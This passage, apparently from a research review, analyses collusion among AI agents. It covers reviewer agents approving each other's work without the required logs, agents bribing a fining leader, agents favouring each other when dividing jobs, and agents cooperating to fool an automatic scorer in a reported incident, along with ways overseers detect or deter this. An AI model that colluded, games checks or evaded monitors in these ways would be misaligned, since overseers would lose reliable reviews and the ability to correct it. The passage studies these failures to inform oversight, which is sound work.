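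Colluders can also demand deposits from each other, which a member forfeits by reporting. Liu and colleagues rely on anonymity to prevent this, since the group can't punish a member it can't identify. In a group of two, however, the accused agent knows who reported it unless an outsider might have seen the deal. A group could also agree that every member forfeits its deposit if anyone reports, which would deter reporting without identifying the reporter.

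The second deposit is meant to discourage false accusations. If all deposits are equal, an agent that accuses m others gains m deposits if the overseer accepts the report and loses one if not. A false accusation is therefore profitable on average if its chance of success exceeds 1/(m + 1).

| Agents accused | Chance of acceptance above which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |

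The reporter's deposit should probably grow with the number of agents accused, because accusing a large group is tempting even with poor evidence. But the deposit also deters honest witnesses whose evidence is weak. A witness that has seen a single colluder and has a 40% chance of convincing the overseer will keep quiet. Only better verification can separate true accusations from false ones, and verification is a problem with AI agents, which may offer summaries or probabilities that are hard to check.

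An agent that delays reporting can profit from the collusion and then from exposing it. Liu and colleagues' scheme pays nothing for reports that arrive after the damage has occurred. Before then, agents have a reason not to wait, because only the first report counts. Suppose that each extra day of collusion earns an agent 2, while being second costs it the reward of 40 and its own deposit of 40. Waiting a day is worthwhile only if the partner's chance of reporting that day is below 2.5%, so agents that trust each other may still wait until just before the deadline.

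Because of the deadline, nobody has a reason to reveal the damage once it has occurred, although the overseer may not have noticed it yet and could still prevent more. A reward that shrinks over time but never reaches zero would keep some incentive to report, provided it always fell by more than the agent could earn by waiting. Liu and colleagues tested their scheme in simulations and with physical robots, and report that it suppressed collusion and brought performance close to that of teams without colluders.

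These schemes all need an agent that knows it has something to report, but two reviewers that collude tacitly may have no agreement to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests adding separate agents that take no part in the task and earn rewards only for detecting suspicious patterns. These agents have no share of the team's reward to lose, so the overseer only has to offer them more than they could get in bribes.

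## Collusion among AI agents in experiments

Two agents can end up approving each other's work without checking it, even if neither proposes this. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in a pair that shares one score. In each episode the two agents check each other's work, and each correct verdict earns 10 points, so both agents see a joint score of 0, 10 or 20. The agents read and remember the score, but it doesn't change the model's parameters during the game.

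Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang designed the game, which lasts ten episodes. Each episode has four steps:

1. Each agent solves a task of its own, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only if it has received the complete log of what the other agent did.
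4. Both agents see the score and learn which verdicts were right. Each then writes a private note, which it keeps for later episodes.

A log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent can send only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rules allow only a rejection. The researchers call an episode collusive if both agents accept anyway.

No agent accepted in the first episode. An agent that rejects sound work then learns that its verdict was wrong, and Qwen3.6-27B, the model in the main experiment, first accepted after an average of two such corrections. After one correction, an agent wrote in its private notes that it should treat the rule as a demand for "sufficient evidence", and it accepted in the next episode. By the sixth episode every agent had accepted at least once, and over the whole game both agents accepted in 65.0% of episodes. For the ten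 models that Shi and colleagues tested, the rate on the same tasks ranged from 14% (Gemma 4 31B) to 85% (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82% of episodes.

### Why unsupported approval pays

Suppose an agent has no log, and the other agent's work is right with probability p. Accepting the work earns an average of 10p points for the verdict and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so accepting is better whenever p is above 1/2. In this game p was about 0.87, so an agent that broke the rule by accepting could expect about 8.7 points, and one that followed it by rejecting could expect about 1.3.

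An overseer might try to fix this by penalising agents that accept faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra penalty of λ. Accepting without the log then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting earns 1 − 2p. Rejecting is better only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

| Chance that the other agent's work is right | Penalty needed |
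|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A penalty that works today will therefore fail once the agents improve. A very large penalty also makes training erratic, because rare accidents dominate the signal.

The harm is greater if the overseer also wants to use the check to identify which agent is faulty, as it is with the coding agents that skip a second test. The untrained model rejected only 25% of the faulty work it reviewed, counting games in which the log could be sent.

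### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues trained the model with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work sound | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, accepting is worse than rejecting for every value of p. The agents still have a reason to send and request logs, because only a verdict based on a complete log can earn +1.

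The training credit was mostly individual. Each verdict received its own reward, and each private note received the reward of the agent's next verdict. Work on a task received +1 if the agent's own answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The exception was messages, which received the average of both agents' rewards because a message affects what both agents can verify. The agents still saw the old joint score throughout training and testing.

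| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents accepted without the log (share of episodes) | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| An agent accepted without the log (share of verdicts) | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents solved their own task | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Agents accepted when the complete log had arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |

The last two rows, which include games without the tight message limit, show that the model did not simply learn to reject everything. The new behaviour also persisted with a reworded rule and with longer or shorter message limits. The model learned it in only 192 training games of six episodes each.

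Without a reward for their own tasks, the agents did worse at both working and reviewing. After four rounds of training, they solved 80.8% of their tasks and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 86.7% and 8.3% under the full method. The agents use the same parameters for both jobs, so a reward aimed only at reviewing can make their work worse.

This is strong evidence that training can remove the habit in this game, although it comes from one training run and ten test sequences. The method needs a rule that a program can check, which the program did here by comparing the text of the messages with the log. A program has no similar way to check a rule such as "accept only if the argument is convincing".

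### Was the shared score to blame?

The incentive to break the rule comes from scoring verdicts by their outcome, and it would exist without a joint score. The calculation above applies to each verdict separately. At p = 0.87, accepting instead of rejecting raises an agent's expected score for its own verdict by 7.4 points. In a team of two with sharing weight a, the agent keeps a fraction 1 − a/2 of that gain, or 7.4 points under individual rewards and 3.7 under a fully shared average. The joint score in this game is a sum, so both agents receive the full 7.4 points. Sharing can shrink the gain from breaking the rule but can't turn it into a loss.

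Sharing does add a different temptation, to talk a partner into accepting without the log. Under the joint score, an agent also gains an average of 7.4 points when its partner does this. If each agent were scored only on its own verdicts, it would gain nothing from its partner's acceptance.

Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that nearly always refused to accept without the log. The untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, about as often as with an untrained partner (72.5%), so it was evidently not returning favours. Much of this collusion looks like two agents separately learning the same bad habit from the same kind of feedback, which may be why it arises so reliably. The overseer ends up with two useless reviewers either way, but measures that make colluders distrust each other, such as bounties for the first to confess, would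 have little effect.

Nobody has yet run the game with individual scores or trained the agents on a pooled version of the evidence reward. By the arithmetic, agents scored individually would still gain from breaking the rules, and a pooled evidence reward would still deter them from doing so.

### When the reward stops

Agents may keep colluding after the scoring rule that led them to collude is removed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used the same game and joint score, but with only two rounds of messages. Once a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono restarted it from that point under different conditions, using 15 pairs from each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. The first row describes separate pairs that never received a score.

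| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never scored | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scoring continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that scoring has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Scoring stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

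The 10-point penalty should have been large enough to deter agents from accepting work without the log. Unlike λ, it applied to every such acceptance, whether or not the work was sound. Accepting then earned 10p − 10 on average, which is less than the 10(1 − p) from rejecting whenever p is below 1. Yet the unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any of the models. The agents had only four episodes to work out why their score had dropped, and GPT-6-Luna changed sharply once a message identified the violation, but the other two models mostly continued as before even after such a message. An overseer who corrects a bad incentive should not expect agents that remember the old one to change immediately.

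Erasing part of an agent's memory usually didn't stop collusion either. Cahyono removed the old messages, the private notes or the reasons given for verdicts, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and removed part.

Replacing one member with a fresh copy stopped the pair from colluding if scoring had also stopped, because the newcomer always followed the rule. The old member still accepted the newcomer's work in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted work less often when paired with a newcomer than with their old partner, so the partner's conduct has some influence. If scoring continued, collusion returned. Within five episodes, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one old member were colluding, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both members were new.

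The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono told colluding agents that they could now send complete logs, they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. He regards the original rule-breaking as a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and its persistence as the real problem. His figures may overstate it because he studied only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes.

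### Paying the agent that hands out fines

Studying side deals requires a different experiment, in which one agent can buy something from another. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 public goods games of 15 rounds, each with five agents, one of whom was the leader. Every agent received 10 points a round. Each point put into the pot returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every agent, whereas the leader alone kept any payment made to it. After the contributions, the leader could fine the others, and the fined points were removed from the game.

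In some games, members could also offer the leader a payment with a note attached. The leader could accept the payment and still fine the member. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its own earnings. They told some leaders to maximise the group's earnings as well, and others to put the group first if the two conflicted.

The leader's share of the pot should make the leader harder to bribe. If each point in the pot returns 0.3 points to each member, a member that keeps its 10 points and escapes a fine gains 7, and the leader loses 3. Any bribe between 3 and 7 would leave both better off than if the member had contributed. At a return of 0.7, the member gains only 3 and the leader loses 7, so no bribe would leave both better off. In models like Tirole's, a share in the team's reward makes a checker more reluctant to expose faults, because exposure costs the team money. Here,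 a share should make the leader more willing to expose free riding, because the free riding itself costs the team money.

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders nevertheless gave much smaller fines to free riders that offered to pay. The table gives the average fine, in points, for members that put nothing into the pot.

| Leader's instructions | No payment offered | Payment offered |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
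| Maximise the group's earnings too | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Telling the leader to put the group first reduced fines overall but did not remove the gap. Some of the gap may not be due to the payments, because members chose whether to offer them. With self-interested leaders, members that had offered a payment and escaped a fine kept offering and free riding about 75% of the time. A leader that was lenient for any reason would therefore receive many offers from free riders, and its low fines would pull down the average in the right-hand column. Assigning offers at random would show how much the payments themselves reduce fines.

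In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, by contrast, members hardly ever offered payments, and leaders were usually no more lenient toward those that did. The groups still did badly because the leaders fined too much. With self-interested leaders, allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 11.5%, as average fines rose by about a quarter and members contributed less.

### When disclosure made things worse

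Baltaji and Varshney also tested disclosure as a remedy. In half of the games, every agent could see what each member had contributed and offered to the leader in earlier rounds, and whom the leader had fined. In some games they replaced one member with a scripted free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. The table shows how disclosure changed the group's total earnings when payments were possible. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

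| Model and leader's instructions | Ordinary members only | With the scripted free rider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group's earnings too | −1.5%* | −12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | −2.0%* | −3.5%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | +3.7%* | −4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group's earnings too | +0.8%* | −6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | +9.1% | −8.6% |

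Without the scripted free rider, the results were mixed, and disclosure clearly helped in one case. When the free rider was present, disclosure reduced earnings in five of the six comparisons. Under self-interested GPT-5.6 Luna leaders, disclosure let the other members see a member pay one point and go unpunished. Their contributions fell from 6.3 points to 3.2, and their payments to the leader rose ninefold, though from almost nothing.

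Imitating bribery can't fully explain the lower contributions, because Claude Haiku 5.5 members also contributed less under two of the three kinds of leader without taking up bribery. Seeing that one member never contributes may discourage the others, even when the leader fines that member. The researchers disclosed contributions, payments and fines together, so their results can't separate these effects.

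The disclosure went to the other members, who could not overrule or replace the leader. They learned that free riding was going on, but their only possible response was to join in. As with Vaid's shared record of accepted cheats, the results support keeping such records for the overseer and not showing them to the whole team by default.

### Collusive talk and collusive action

Agents can also collude by favouring each other when they divide up work. *Colosseum* told all the agents to maximise a joint reward, the sum of the rewards credited to each agent. The tasks were scheduling patients and supplies in hospitals, assigning software jobs, and arranging meetings. *Colosseum* measured collusion by how far the joint reward fell below what the team achieves in normal operation.

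They also measure whether the suspected colluders did better than their teammates. For each agent, they calculate how much more credit it could have received by changing only its own choice. The suspected colluders had an advantage if this gap was smaller for them than for the others.

Colluding agents can gain an advantage without reducing the team's joint reward. Suppose four agents would normally be credited with 10 each, but two of them arrange to take the best jobs and get 12 each, leaving 8 each for the others. The joint reward is still 40. The pair gains under individual rewards but not under a fully shared reward, so sharing across the whole team removes the incentive for this kind of favouritism.

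To test whether agents would collude without being told to, the researchers gave two members of a team a private way to talk and compared the results with those of a team without one. In another version, they also told the pair to maximise its own combined reward. A separate language model rated how collusive the conversations looked on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Out of 19 models | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
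|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| The rating of its conversation rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

The count of 11 is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the private channel had no effect, about half of the models would show some rise by luck, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which could improve its results without collusion, and it had little effect on the joint reward. The count of 15 in the right-hand column is stronger evidence of collusion. The instruction used there amounts to a shared reward for part of the team, so the result suggests that an overseer who divides a large team into small reward-sharing groups may create factions if the groups compete for the same jobs.

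Models whose conversations looked more collusive did not gain a larger advantage. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it), but with only 19 models, neither value is clearly different from zero. The researchers found cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude and then mostly made ordinary choices. Some of these agents lacked the means to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aim, whereas pairs of ordinary departments often failed.

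An overseer who only reads messages would therefore accuse some harmless pairs and miss others that quietly take the best jobs. Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports that published detectors mostly pick up whether an agent was told to collude, not whether it chose to. Comparing actions with a known best result avoids both problems, but the task must be simple enough for the overseer to calculate that result. *Colosseum* uses tasks with a single round of decisions for this reason, and its measure also assumes that the overseer already knows which agents to suspect.

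### A hard case for the definition

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated in trying to fool the automatic scorer, even though they had no shared reward, and that some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of this improved their scores.

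Collusion is better defined as coordination intended to raise the agents' own payoffs at the expense of the overseer's goal, whether or not those payoffs rise. A cartel that misjudges the market and loses money is still a cartel. No payoff rose in this case, but the agents' written reasoning made fairly clear which payoffs they were trying to obtain, so their coordination still counts as collusion.

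The agents that put their own tasks at risk are harder to fit into the definition. Each lowered its own chance of success to raise the chances of others, as a member of a team with a fully shared reward might. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a habit from training in which agents were meant to work together. If so, a shared reward in training can affect how agents behave in later tasks without a common reward. The definition would then have to count the payoffs of the group the agents thought they belonged to, which the overseer may not have set up.
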